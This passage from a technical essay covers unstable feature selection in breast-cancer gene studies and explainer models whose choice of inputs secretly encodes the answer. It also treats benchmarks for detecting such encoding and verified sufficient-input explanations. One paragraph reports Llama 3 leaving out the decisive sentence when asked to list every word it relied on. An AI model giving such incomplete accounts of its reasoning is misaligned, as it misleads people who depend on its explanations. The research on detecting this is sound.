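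Most of what the lists share seems to be information about how fast the tumor's cells are dividing. Venet and colleagues took the 131 genes whose activity most closely followed that of PCNA, a protein involved in copying DNA, across healthy tissues. They used the median activity of these genes as an index of cell division. When they statistically removed this index from the tumor data, most published lists lost nearly all their association with survival. Deleting known cell-division genes from a list does not have the same effect, because 58% of the genes on the array correlate with the index. Venet and colleagues stress that they have not shown that cell division drives the disease.

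In this case, a quantity computed from many genes describes what the lists have in common better than any single gene does. *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* reports a similar pattern for biological functions, where the 70-gene list and a "wound-response" list share only two genes but are both enriched for 142 of the same gene groups from the literature. Since cell division affects so many genes, this overlap may reflect the same signal.

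Models with similar accuracy across a group can still disagree about individual patients. Fan, Oh and colleagues (2006), in *Concordance among Gene-Expression–Based Predictors for Breast Cancer*, ran five predictors, not including the Rotterdam list, on the 295 Dutch patients. Four of the five predicted survival. The 70-gene model and the recurrence score put 239 patients, or 81%, in the same risk category. By chance, they would agree on 53%, given how many patients each model rates as high risk. The two models gave the other 56 patients opposite prognoses.

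### Why the lasso drops one of two similar inputs

Neither the Dutch list of 2002 nor the Rotterdam list came from a lasso. Both teams ranked genes individually, as Yang and Zhao did with their fields. The lasso selects inputs and fits a model in one step, which adds another source of instability, because similar inputs push each other out. For n patients with outcomes yᵢ and inputs xᵢⱼ, the lasso finds the weights βⱼ that minimize

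(1/2n) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ · Σⱼ |βⱼ|

The first part is the prediction error, and the second is a penalty on the total size of the weights, with λ setting its strength. An input gets a weight of exactly zero when any other weight would add more to the penalty than it takes off the error.

Suppose that two inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of ρ with each other. Their correlations with the outcome, which also has variance 1, are c₁ and c₂, with c₁ slightly larger. The charge is the same whether a total weight of 0.3 is on one input or split between both, so the fit decides. With only input 1 in the model, its weight is c₁ − λ. The part of the outcome still unexplained has a covariance of c₂ − ρ(c₁ − λ) with input 2, and the lasso leaves input 2 out if this is no larger than λ. Rearranging gives the condition

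c₁ − c₂ ≥ (1 − ρ)(c₁ − λ)

For ρ = 0.99, c₁ = 0.50 and λ = 0.20, the right-hand side is 0.003. If c₂ is 0.49, the lasso drops input 2. If another sample of patients gives c₁ = 0.49 and c₂ = 0.50, the lasso drops input 1 instead. The two models' predictions have a correlation of 0.99.

Such reversals would be common. If the two inputs are equally good in the whole population, the difference between their correlations in a sample of 77 patients has a standard deviation of about 0.014 (for normally distributed data), several times the 0.003 needed to exclude one of them. The lasso would keep exactly one input in about five samples out of six, and it would be equally likely to keep either one.

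Ridge regression avoids the problem by penalizing squared weights. The penalty for two weights of 0.15 is half the penalty for a single weight of 0.3, so similar inputs share the weight. But ridge regression keeps every input, so it doesn't produce a list of selected genes.

### The model's inputs and the disease's causes

Each published list shows exactly which genes its model uses, just as the list of eight fields did for the kidney model. But a gene's presence on a list doesn't show that it drives the disease. Its activity may predict the outcome only because it rises when cells divide. To show that the gene makes the cancer spread, researchers would have to alter it in tumor cells or animals and observe the effect.

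Genes left out of a list may still be informative. The gene EZH2, which makes cancers more aggressive, ranked 92nd on van 't Veer's training patients, and the cancer gene NRAS ranked 260th, so neither made the top 70. Ein-Dor and colleagues therefore treat building a prognostic test and looking for drug targets as separate tasks, and they recommend searching all survival-related genes for targets. They also suggest that an important gene could rank low if it controls the spread of only one subtype of tumor, because its correlation with survival across all patients would be weak.

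### Keeping the inputs that recur

Stability selection is a method for finding inputs that don't depend on the accidents of one sample. The analyst draws many random subsamples, usually half the data each, runs the lasso on each one, and keeps the inputs that it selects in at least a share π of the runs. If the lasso selects q inputs per run on average out of p candidates, the expected number of false selections is at most

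q² / ((2π − 1) · p)

With 5,852 genes, 70 selected per run and a threshold of 80%, the bound is 1.4 false selections. This assumes that the lasso does no worse than random guessing and is equally likely to select any of the irrelevant genes. Gene data probably violate the second assumption, because the lasso is more likely to select an irrelevant gene if it correlates with a relevant one.

Near-duplicate inputs can also both be left off the final list. If the two similar inputs in the lasso example are tied in the full data, each will appear in slightly under 60% of the runs. Neither reaches the threshold, so the list omits information that nearly every run used. Treating groups of similar inputs as single candidates would avoid this, but the list would then contain groups rather than individual genes.

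A list can also be stable but wrong. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, simulated data in which they knew the relevant inputs. They measured stability by the Jaccard index, the number of inputs two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. On a non-linear problem, the lasso scored a perfect 1.00 even without subsampling, but it made the same mistakes every time, so its accuracy was low.

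### Competing against synthetic copies

The knockoff method compares each input with a synthetic copy of itself. The analyst generates the copies without using the outcome, and swapping any input with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all the inputs and copies unchanged. The copy of a gene must therefore correlate with every other gene exactly as the original does.

The analyst then fits a lasso to the originals and copies together and computes

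Wⱼ = |weight of input j| − |weight of its copy|

A positive Wⱼ means that the original won. An irrelevant input is equally likely to win or lose, so the number of wins by copies gives an estimate of how many irrelevant originals won. For a cut-off t, the estimated share of false selections is

(1 + number of inputs with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of inputs with Wⱼ ≥ t)

The analyst uses the smallest t that brings this share down to a chosen target. If 40 originals and three copies win by at least t, the estimate is 4/40, which meets a target of 10%. The method then guarantees that the share of false selections is at most 10% on average over repeated samples, whatever the relationship between inputs and outcome.

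The guarantee requires knowing the joint distribution of the inputs, which is hard to estimate for 5,852 genes from 96 patients. Another version of the method doesn't require this, but it assumes a linear model with normally distributed noise and needs at least as many patients as inputs. The method applies to any set of measured quantities, including the internal features of a neural network.

Near-duplicate inputs reduce the method's power. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.99 and each copy is equally correlated with its original, the swapping requirement forces that correlation to be at least 0.98. An original can rarely score much higher than such a close copy, so the method will often select neither input. The bound on false selections still holds, but the analyst learns little about that pair.

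### Redundant inputs

In the knockoff method, an input is irrelevant if it adds nothing once all the other inputs are known. Two exact duplicates are therefore both irrelevant, because each makes the other redundant. Zheng and Raskutti use the same definition in their method, MinShap, which takes the minimum of an input's contributions over all orders in which the inputs can be added, whereas the Shapley value takes the average.

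Their example is a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome, with independent noise of variance 1 added at each step. An input's contribution is the additional variance in the outcome that it explains when added to a set of inputs.

| Input | Contributions over the six orders | Average (Shapley value) | Minimum (MinShap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
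| X₂ | 1, 0, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| X₃ | 1, 2, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.83 | 1 |

Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ add nothing to the prediction. Their Shapley values are still positive because they improve the prediction in orders where they are added before X₃. MinShap keeps only X₃.

The minimum identifies redundancy correctly only if an input that adds nothing to some set of inputs still adds nothing when that set is enlarged. Zheng and Raskutti call this condition null monotonicity. It fails when an outcome depends only on whether two fair coin flips match. Neither flip alone helps predict the outcome, but the two together predict it exactly, so MinShap would drop both. Zheng and Raskutti assume that such exact cancellations don't occur and that the outcome doesn't influence the inputs.

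An unmeasured cause can create the same problem. Suppose a microarray reading is the sum of a gene's true activity and background glow, and a second input records the glow. The glow alone is unrelated to the disease, but subtracting it from the reading recovers the true activity. MinShap would discard the glow because it contributes nothing when it is the first input added.

In simulations with 20 inputs and 3,000 cases, MinShap had Jaccard scores of 0.78 to 0.98 on four problems. A standard alternative, which refits the model without each input in turn, scored 0.67 to 0.74. Adding stability selection brought the alternative to a similar level but took much longer. Gene studies have far more inputs than patients, so these results may not carry over. MinShap would also need more computation there, since its basic version fits a new model each time it adds an input.

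### Ranges across equally accurate models

Some researchers study all the models in a class that have an error within a small tolerance of the best, rather than choosing a single model. This collection is often called a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The researchers report the range of each input's weights or importance scores across the set. An input is indispensable if every model in the set relies on it.

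The two similar inputs from the lasso example show how wide these ranges can be. If each has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome and they have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, the best linear model gives each a weight of about 0.25. Among linear models whose error exceeds the minimum by at most 1% of the outcome's variance, the weight of input 1 can be anywhere from −0.46 to 0.96, as long as the weight of input 2 compensates, so even its sign is uncertain. The sum of the two weights, however, must stay between 0.40 and 0.60. The data determine the inputs' combined effect fairly well but barely constrain how to divide it between them. Combining inputs doesn't always bring stability, though, and the features that sparse autoencoders learn can differ between training runs.

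These ranges depend on the model class and the tolerance, both of which the analyst must choose. Finding the whole set is practical for linear models and small decision trees but much harder for large networks.

Ein-Dor and colleagues' classifiers are a sample from such a set, though the study did not map the whole set. The top 70 genes and the seven lower-ranked groups had no genes in common but predicted equally well on the same patients, so no single gene was indispensable within that class of classifiers.

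## Feature selectors that encode the answer in their choice

The kidney and breast-cancer studies each produced one list of inputs for all patients. But a measurement that decides one patient's diagnosis can be irrelevant to another's, so several methods choose a different small set of inputs for each case. They train two neural networks together. A selector receives the whole record and picks a few inputs, and a predictor receives only those inputs and predicts the outcome.

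For text, the design goes back to Lei and colleagues in 2016, as *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) recounts. Two later methods, L2X and INVASE, applied it to other data, including images and hospital records. L2X shows the same number of inputs in every case. INVASE lets the number vary and minimizes

average of [ −log q(y | inputs shown) + λ · number of inputs shown ]

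where q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct outcome y, and λ sets the charge for each input.

A feature selector processes the whole record before picking inputs, and the predictor can tell which inputs it picked as well as their values. The choice itself can therefore carry the answer, a flaw in explanations that DeYoung and colleagues treated as faithful by construction. Because of this flaw, L2X and INVASE now serve mainly as baselines for newer designs.

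### How a choice becomes a code

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives the example of a system that distinguishes bacterial pneumonia from a common cold. The selector predicts the diagnosis from the full record, then shows the predictor the patient's height if the diagnosis is pneumonia and hair colour if it is a cold. In training, the predictor learns that a visible height means pneumonia, whatever the height is. Its predictions are as accurate as the selector's, but the explanation for every pneumonia patient is "height".

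Changing the inputs exposes the code. Replacing a height of 182 cm with 155 cm leaves the prediction unchanged, but showing the predictor the height of a patient with a cold, instead of their hair colour, changes the prediction to pneumonia. The explanation also leaves out the key step, in which the selector works out the diagnosis from symptoms and laboratory results.

The training objective rewards this behaviour. Suppose that three measurements together determine the diagnosis and λ is 0.1. Showing all three adds a penalty of 0.3 per patient, while the code adds 0.1 and predicts just as well. Showing nothing for colds would reduce the penalty for those patients to zero. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that if the inputs fully determine the class, and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the best solution to an objective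 like INVASE's shows at most one input per case. When the outcome is uncertain, different selections can stand for different probabilities.

### The experiments that exposed the code

Jethani and colleagues trained several selectors on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, and tested them on another 10,000. For each method, they chose the setting that showed the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of a model that used the whole image, and for L2X that setting showed one pixel.

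The team trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, to measure how well the visible pixels alone predicted the digit. Each pixel in its training images had a 50% chance of being hidden, regardless of the digit, so the pattern of hidden pixels contained no information about the answer. The comparison included the team's own remedy, REAL-X, and a control, BASE-X, which used the same optimization technique as REAL-X but trained its selector and predictor together.

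| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

EVAL-X classified the ten digits with accuracy close to chance when given the pixels L2X selected. BASE-X encoded some digits, such as 1 and 7, by selecting few pixels or none. INVASE selected mostly the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimization.

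L2X's drop may be exaggerated, because an image with one visible pixel is unlike anything in EVAL-X's training data. Random hiding leaves about 392 pixels visible and almost never fewer than 330. The explanation still fails, though, since one pixel's brightness cannot distinguish ten digits with 96% accuracy.

The team repeated the comparison on 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. Two radiologists also ranked the methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected features gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the others ranged from 2.29 to 3.57. This ranking measures plausibility, so the EVAL-X scores are better evidence of faithfulness.

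A selector can also omit an input that determines which other inputs matter (a switch). Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. A heart scan may best predict survival if troponin is abnormal, while a chest X-ray may be more informative if it is normal. A selector that shows only the relevant image can leave out troponin, because the choice of image already reveals whether troponin was abnormal. The explanation then shows an informative input but omits why it is informative.

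In three simulated problems with 11 inputs, the sign of the eleventh input determined which of the other ten affected the outcome. The eleventh input therefore mattered in every case, but L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. REAL-X always selected it.

### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues turned these failures into a definition. Let v be a set of inputs, and let E = 1 mean that the selector picked exactly that set. The explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

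P(y | values of v, E = 1) ≠ P(y | values of v)

A selector encodes when someone who knows the displayed values could learn more about the outcome by also knowing that the selector selected them. A fixed list of features never encodes, because it is the same for everyone.

One of their examples uses three fair coins. If coin 3 lands heads, the outcome copies coin 1 with probability 0.9. If coin 3 lands tails, the outcome copies coin 2 with probability 0.9. A selector could show coin 1 in the first case and coin 2 in the second, and never show coin 3. A reader who knows only that coin 1 landed heads should give a heads outcome a probability of 0.7, because coin 1 matters in only half of all cases, but a reader who also knows the selector's rule should say 0.9. This encoding is less extreme than showing height for pneumonia, since the displayed coin does affect the outcome, but it still hides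 coin 3, which determines which of the other two coins matters.

EVAL-X does not reliably penalize this. Its score can be the average logarithm of the probability that it gives to the true outcome, based on the displayed values alone. Puli and colleagues' replacement, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty: a constant α times the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of inputs, given the values shown. With α = 20, the value they used, the coin example gives these scores:

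| Coins shown | EVAL-X | Information from the choice | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin 3 always | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Coin 1 always | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Coin 1 or 2, depending on coin 3 | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Coin 3 and the coin it points to | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

With no limit on length, EVAL-X gives the best score to the complete explanation in the last row. With a limit of one coin, it gives the best score to the explanation that encodes, because the selector uses the hidden coin 3 to choose the coin that is more likely to be right. STRIPE-X ranks that explanation last. A score below −0.69, the score for predicting this outcome without any inputs, is a sign of encoding. However, STRIPE-X needs more trained models to estimate the penalty, and a large α magnifies their errors.

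EVAL-X is also easy to game. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built explanations of film-review classifications using nothing from the classifier except its predicted labels. With ten words per review, the explanations scored 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, high enough to escape detection.

The same omission occurs when a language model writes the explanation. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short film reviews with one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film. The last sentence of each review either left the adjectives as they were or switched which one applied to the film. The prompt asked for the sentiment and every word the model had relied on. In over 70% of cases, Llama 3 listed the adjective that described the film but left out the last sentence, which determined which adjective that was. On the five most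 common selections, the STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

### Training the predictor on random subsets

REAL-X prevents the predictor from learning the selector's code. Its predictor trains on records in which each input has a 50% chance of being hidden, independently of the values. The selector then learns to pick a small set of inputs from which this predictor can predict accurately. The pneumonia code fails because height is visible equally often for patients with pneumonia and patients with colds in the predictor's training data.

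However, the predictor has to handle every possible subset of the inputs. There are 2,048 subsets of 11 inputs and about 10²³⁶ subsets of 784 pixels. Jethani and colleagues think this is also why REAL-X selects slightly more irrelevant inputs. On the first simulated problem, 10.7% of its selections were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

REAL-X still encodes the answer when it can show only a few inputs. In the coin example, its predictor gives a probability of 0.7 to whichever side coin 1 shows. Because the predictor is trained on random subsets, it cannot learn a code from the selector. But the selector can still use coin 3 to decide which coin to display, and this scores better than any choice of a single coin that does not encode the answer. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one input on simulated data with a switch, it left out the switch and showed the input that the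 switch pointed to in at least 80% of cases.

They found the same on images made of four patches, where the colour of one patch determined which of two animal photographs supplied the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X always selected the relevant photograph and never the colour.

### Choosing inputs one at a time

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, derive a condition that rules out every such code. The probability of selecting a set of features must depend only on the values of those features. If changing an unselected feature's value could change the selection, the selection may reveal something about that value.

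Their method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), meets the condition by building each selection in steps:

1. All inputs start hidden, so the first choice follows the same probabilities for every case.
2. The selector receives the values revealed so far and either stops or picks another input.
3. A revealed input stays revealed.
4. When the selector stops, the predictor uses the revealed values.

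In the coin example, SUWR would reveal coin 3 first, then coin 1 or coin 2 depending on coin 3's result. Similarly, a doctor might order a troponin test and use the result to choose a scan.

In most settings, a selector that doesn't leak must choose the first input to show without looking at any values. Suppose that a selector must show exactly one of two coins. Without leakage, the probability of showing each coin can depend only on that coin's value. The two probabilities must add up to 1 for all four combinations of values, which is possible only if both are constant. So if every combination of values can occur, a method that always shows exactly one input and bases its choice on the values must leak. Avoiding leakage may require showing more inputs.

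Oosterhuis and colleagues used this condition to test older methods. They grouped ten binary inputs into five pairs, multiplied the two values in each pair, and squared the sum of the products to get the outcome. Perfect prediction without leakage takes 7.5 inputs on average, because it requires one input from each pair, plus the other whenever the first is 1. TabNet, which selects and predicts within a single network, predicted perfectly with two inputs. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X also exceeded the best accuracy possible without leakage for the number of inputs they showed, but SUWR did not.

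On held-out data with a switch, SUWR always selected the switch, but its results on avoiding irrelevant inputs were mixed. In one problem, irrelevant inputs made up 20.0% of SUWR's selections, 41.9% of REAL-X's and 10.2% of INVASE's, though INVASE selected the switch in only 56% of cases.

SUWR also needs more computation, because the selector runs again at every step. On pictures of clothing, the team therefore revealed pixels in patches of nine. The model correctly classified one bag from three patches on its edges and an empty patch at the top. This explanation includes everything the predictor received, but the reader still has to work out why those patches indicate a bag.

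### Random values in place of blanks

Researchers who work with text call a similar problem "degeneration". If a selector picks a comma in every negative review, the predictor can learn that a comma means "negative". According to *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025), proposed remedies include training the selector and predictor at different rates, having them share an encoder, and adding noise to the selected words. The paper also cites a 2022 argument that some proposed remedies cannot guarantee success.

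In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) keep joint training but replace hidden values with random draws from the data, so that the predictor cannot recognize a blank. They tested this on simulated problems with a switch that was equally likely to be positive or negative. The median rate of selecting the switch was 100% for Hide&Seek and REAL-X, about 51% for INVASE and about 58% for L2X. Their analysis of the code suggests a rate near 50%, because a system can, for example, hide the switch whenever it is positive, and the predictor can treat the blank as meaning "positive".

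Ellinson and colleagues describe REAL-X as free of leakage, which conflicts with the two 2024 papers. The switch test used by Ellinson and colleagues lets REAL-X select as many inputs as it needs, whereas Puli and colleagues allowed it only one. A perfect score on the switch test therefore doesn't rule out leakage when explanations have to be short.

They also claim that leakage is impossible in an idealized version of Hide&Seek, which either keeps an input or replaces it completely, drawing replacements that fit the values shown. This claim is too strong. Suppose the outcome equals coin 2 and is unrelated to coin 1. The selector always replaces coin 2 with a new toss. It shows coin 1 if that coin matches the outcome, and otherwise replaces it with a new toss too. The value the predictor receives for coin 1 then matches the outcome with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, instead of the 0.5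 expected from an unrelated coin. The values still look like two fair coins, so the idealized conditions hold. Training would normally favour showing coin 2, which predicts perfectly, so the example shows a gap in the proof rather than a failure in practice.

The tested version of Hide&Seek can also pass the predictor information that the explanation leaves out. It mixes each input value with noise rather than hiding any input completely, and it counts an input as selected if more than half of the mixture is the real value. An input with a share of 40% doesn't appear in the explanation, but the predictor still receives part of it. Correlated inputs also cause errors. In the problems with a switch, on real credit-card records with simulated outcomes, 28% to 39% of the inputs that Hide&Seek selected were irrelevant.

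### When removal makes an input strange

Hiding inputs is also the usual way to test explanations of an existing model, and it causes problems even when no selector is encoding the answer. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) describes a classifier that tells cows from camels. If someone paints the sky a uniform colour to check that it doesn't matter, the prediction may change drastically because the model has never received such a picture, even if it ignores the sky in ordinary photographs. LIME's grey patches carry the same risk, and so do sufficiency scores, since few real reviews consist of a handful of scattered words.

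One remedy is to fill the gap with something realistic, such as another sky. For images, this usually requires a large generative model, which can have its own biases and is hard to interpret. Filling in realistic values can also credit inputs that the explained model doesn't use, which is the same problem observational Shapley values have.

Bhalla and colleagues instead adapt the model. Their method, DiET, alternates between searching for the smallest part of each image that preserves the model's output and adjusting the model so that erasing the rest has little effect. A second term in the objective keeps the adapted model's outputs close to the original's. The resulting explanation describes the adapted model, and applies to the original only to the extent that the two work alike.

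### Retraining after removal

A more common answer is to retrain. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR (remove and retrain), which removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from both the training and the test images, then trains a new model on what is left. Since the new model has trained on images with gaps, a fall in accuracy should reflect the lost information rather than the unfamiliarity of the gaps. By this test, many methods based on a network's gradients ranked pixels no better than chance. Researchers have since used ROAR and its variants on images, text, graphs and time series, as *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) notes.

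The objection to ROAR is that the retrained model is not the one the explanation describes. Suppose a kidney model uses serum creatinine and ignores an exact copy of it in another column. Blanking the first column would ruin the model's predictions, but a retrained model could use the copy and predict just as well. ROAR would therefore rate creatinine as unimportant. That rating is correct about what the remaining data can predict but wrong about the original model. Yang and Zhao's kidney models showed a similar gap for hypertension.

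*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) defends retraining by arguing that similar architectures tend to learn similar classifiers. That may hold for large image networks, but overlapping inputs weaken the argument, as Ein-Dor and colleagues' breast-cancer classifiers show. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant inputs can mislead ROAR for simple rules that ignore some inputs, and they recommend recomputing importance scores after each retraining in such cases. They consider ROAR valid for the deep networks they studied.

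Tests that retrain a model can also reward explanations that rely on the selector's code. If a test trains a new model on only the selected inputs, that model can learn that a visible height means pneumonia, just as the original predictor did, and the worthless explanation gets a perfect score. A test that removes the selected inputs can miss the code in the three-coin example. After the displayed coin is removed, the other two carry no information about the outcome, so both ROAR and a similar test called FRESH give the explanation a perfect score even though it leaves out coin 3.

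An evaluator trained on random removals, like EVAL-X, avoids both the unfamiliar gaps and the pneumonia code, at least when the test hides about as many inputs as the training did. To test an explanation of a particular model, the evaluator can be trained on that model's outputs instead of the true outcomes, an option that follows from the distinction Puli and colleagues draw between explaining a model and explaining data. But the evaluator is still a second model, and its output for a partly hidden input is an estimate of what the first would do. For some models, a tester can avoid estimates by proving that the output stays the same whatever values the hidden inputs take.

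## Sets of inputs proven sufficient for a prediction

The strictest explanation in original inputs comes with a proof. A sufficient set is a set of inputs which, held at their present values, fix the model's output whatever the other inputs are. For a model f and a case x, a set S is sufficient if

f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every allowed input z

DeYoung and colleagues compute their sufficiency score by removing the other inputs in only one way. A proof of sufficiency covers every allowed replacement for those inputs, so the result doesn't depend on which blank value is used. The proof also applies to the original model, without retraining it or using a second model to evaluate the explanation.

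All the inputs together are always sufficient, so researchers look for minimal sets, which stop being sufficient if they lose any single input.

### Freeing one input at a time

A deletion procedure finds a minimal set in one pass through the inputs:

1. Hold every input at its present value.
2. Free one input, along with any freed earlier, and ask a verifier (a program that proves properties of models) whether the output can now change.
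3. If it can't, leave the input free. If it can, hold the input again and keep it in the set.
4. Go on to the next input until each has had one turn.

One pass through the inputs is enough because freeing more inputs only adds ways for the output to change, so an input that had to be kept early in the pass is still needed at the end.

The function f = (a AND b) OR c outputs 1 at a = b = c = 1. If the procedure tries to free the inputs in the order a, b, c, it can free a and b because c alone keeps the output at 1. Freeing c as well would allow an output of 0, so the result is {c}. If the procedure starts with c, it can free c because a and b together keep the output at 1. It then has to keep both a and b, so the result is {a, b}.

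Both sets are proven minimal, and they share no inputs, so a proof doesn't make the explanation unique. The breast-cancer gene lists differed partly because the patients did, but here the two explanations are for the same prediction by the same model. A test that changes one input at a time would miss all three inputs, giving each a score of zero, because no single change affects the output.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that the number of minimal sets can grow in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n, where n is the number of inputs. Suppose a model answers yes when at least 12 of 24 binary inputs are 1. If all 24 are 1, any 12 of them form a minimal set, so there are 2,704,156 minimal sets.

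A set can also be sufficient for every case at once. The minimal such set is unique and contains exactly the inputs that can change the output in at least one case. For (a AND b) OR c, it contains all three inputs, so it gives little information about any particular case. The eight fields of the kidney model are sufficient in this sense by construction.

### Which models allow a fast answer

Bassan, Amir and Katz also classify how hard these problems are for models with yes-or-no inputs. In the table, "fast" means that the time needed to solve the problem grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

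| Task | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check one set for one case | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest set for one case | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find the smallest set for all cases | Fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Count the replacements that keep the output | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Nobody knows a fast method for any of the tasks with a complexity class in the table, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For a neural network, even checking whether one set is sufficient is hard. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still, because there are exponentially many candidates and checking each one is hard.

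A linear classifier's individual predictions are easy to explain because each input affects the total separately. Suppose a classifier with inputs of 0 or 1 answers yes when 3a + 2b + c exceeds 2.5, and all three inputs are 1. The total is 6, and changing b and c can lower it only to 3, so {a} is sufficient for the answer. In general, a smallest sufficient set can be found by fixing inputs one at a time, starting with those that could lower the total most, until the rest can no longer reverse the answer.

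For a single decision tree, the deletion procedure finds a minimal set quickly, but finding the smallest such set is hard. These results don't automatically apply to the kidney study's forests of 300 trees.

### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network verifier calculates the range of values each unit can take. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) work through a toy network with three inputs and two classes. At the input (0, 1, 1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46, so the network predicts class 2. To test whether the second and third inputs are sufficient, they let the first vary from 0 to 1. One hidden unit adds twice the first input, twice the second and once the third, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through the network gives 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. The ranges don't overlap, which proves that the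 first input cannot change the class.

In larger networks, these ranges often become too wide to settle the question, so the verifier splits the problem into cases. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero when its input is negative and passes it on unchanged otherwise, so treating the two cases separately gives narrower ranges. Each split can double the work, so verifiers usually have a time limit. A check can therefore end with a proof, with a counterexample (an allowed input that gets a different output), or with no answer. If there is no answer, the deletion procedure keeps the input in the set, so the final set is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

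*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) used this approach to explain image classifiers. Its network for handwritten digits had two hidden layers of ten units each and an accuracy of 92.26%. Freed pixels could change by up to 5% of their range. The resulting sets averaged 180.6 of the 784 pixels and took 175 seconds each to compute. The procedure first tried to free the pixels that had the least effect on the network's confidence when changed individually. When it tried pixels in random order instead, the sets averaged 294.2 pixels. For road signs, with changes of up to 0.5%, the sets averaged 357.0 pixels and took 854 seconds each.

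These sets include some pixels from the black background. For example, the set for a "2" includes background pixels that might turn the digit into a "0" or a "3" if they were white. For each pixel it proves necessary, the verifier also produces a counterexample that anyone with access to the network can run to confirm that the output changes. Repeating the proof of sufficiency requires a verifier and the network's weights.

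Later systems run fewer checks or make each check faster. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, a successor to VeriX that frees pixels in groups and divides a group only when the check on it fails. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) also reuse the splits from earlier checks and start each search for a counterexample from the input that came closest to being one in the previous search. On networks with 20 or 100 ReLU units, their method was up to 16 times as fast as testing groups alone. They also tested it on much larger networks.

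| ReLU units | Images | Largest change to a freed pixel (share of range) | Average set size | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Digits | 0.10 | 70.9 of 784 pixels | 21 seconds |
| 100 | Digits | 0.20 | 82.7 of 784 | 48 seconds |
| 24,600 | Digits | 0.25 | 254.7 of 784 | 10 minutes |
| 230,000 | Digits | 0.25 | 456.7 of 784 | 74 minutes |
| 230,000 | Small colour photographs | 0.06 | 733.3 of 1,024 | 109 minutes |

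The sets grow partly because the permitted changes get larger, and the results for the largest network are averages over only three images. Even so, a set of 733 pixels out of 1,024 explains very little. The two larger networks were also trained to be provably robust to small changes, so ordinary networks of that size would probably be harder to verify.

Many of these pixels may not be necessary. With the standard deletion procedure, the verifier found no counterexamples on the two larger networks, so every pixel in their sets was included because its check timed out. For these networks, De Palma and colleagues therefore label a pixel "unknown" when its check times out and let it vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the largest digit network, this gave an average of 207 pixels with a counterexample and 249 unknown pixels.

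However, these counterexamples don't prove that the set is minimal, because they may also change unknown pixels, which the explanation holds fixed. This happens in the paper's example, a tumor classifier with nine inputs. The standard procedure keeps inputs 6, 7 and 9 and proves that those three are sufficient. The new procedure also keeps input 8 and labels it as having a counterexample.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues save time by shrinking the network. They merge units that behave similarly and widen the ranges to cover the error this introduces, so any set of inputs proven sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. In their toy example, the third input alone is sufficient, but merging all three hidden units gives output ranges of 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap, so the check is inconclusive. Merging only two units gives ranges of 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which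 don't overlap, so the input is proven sufficient. On real networks, the method starts with a small version and restores units only when a check fails. The average time fell from 208 to 122 seconds for digits and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for road signs.

Other researchers avoid repeated checks by training a network to output both a prediction and a set of inputs meant to be sufficient for it. The set may not be sufficient, so a verifier still has to prove that it is.

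### Which changes to allow

Sufficient sets are larger when the proof must cover every possible input, including combinations that never occur. Suppose a kidney model predicts disease when hemoglobin and packed cell volume are both low. For a patient with low values in both, the minimal set contains both fields, because fixing only one would allow the other to be normal. But the two nearly always fall together, so among real patients either field alone would be almost enough.

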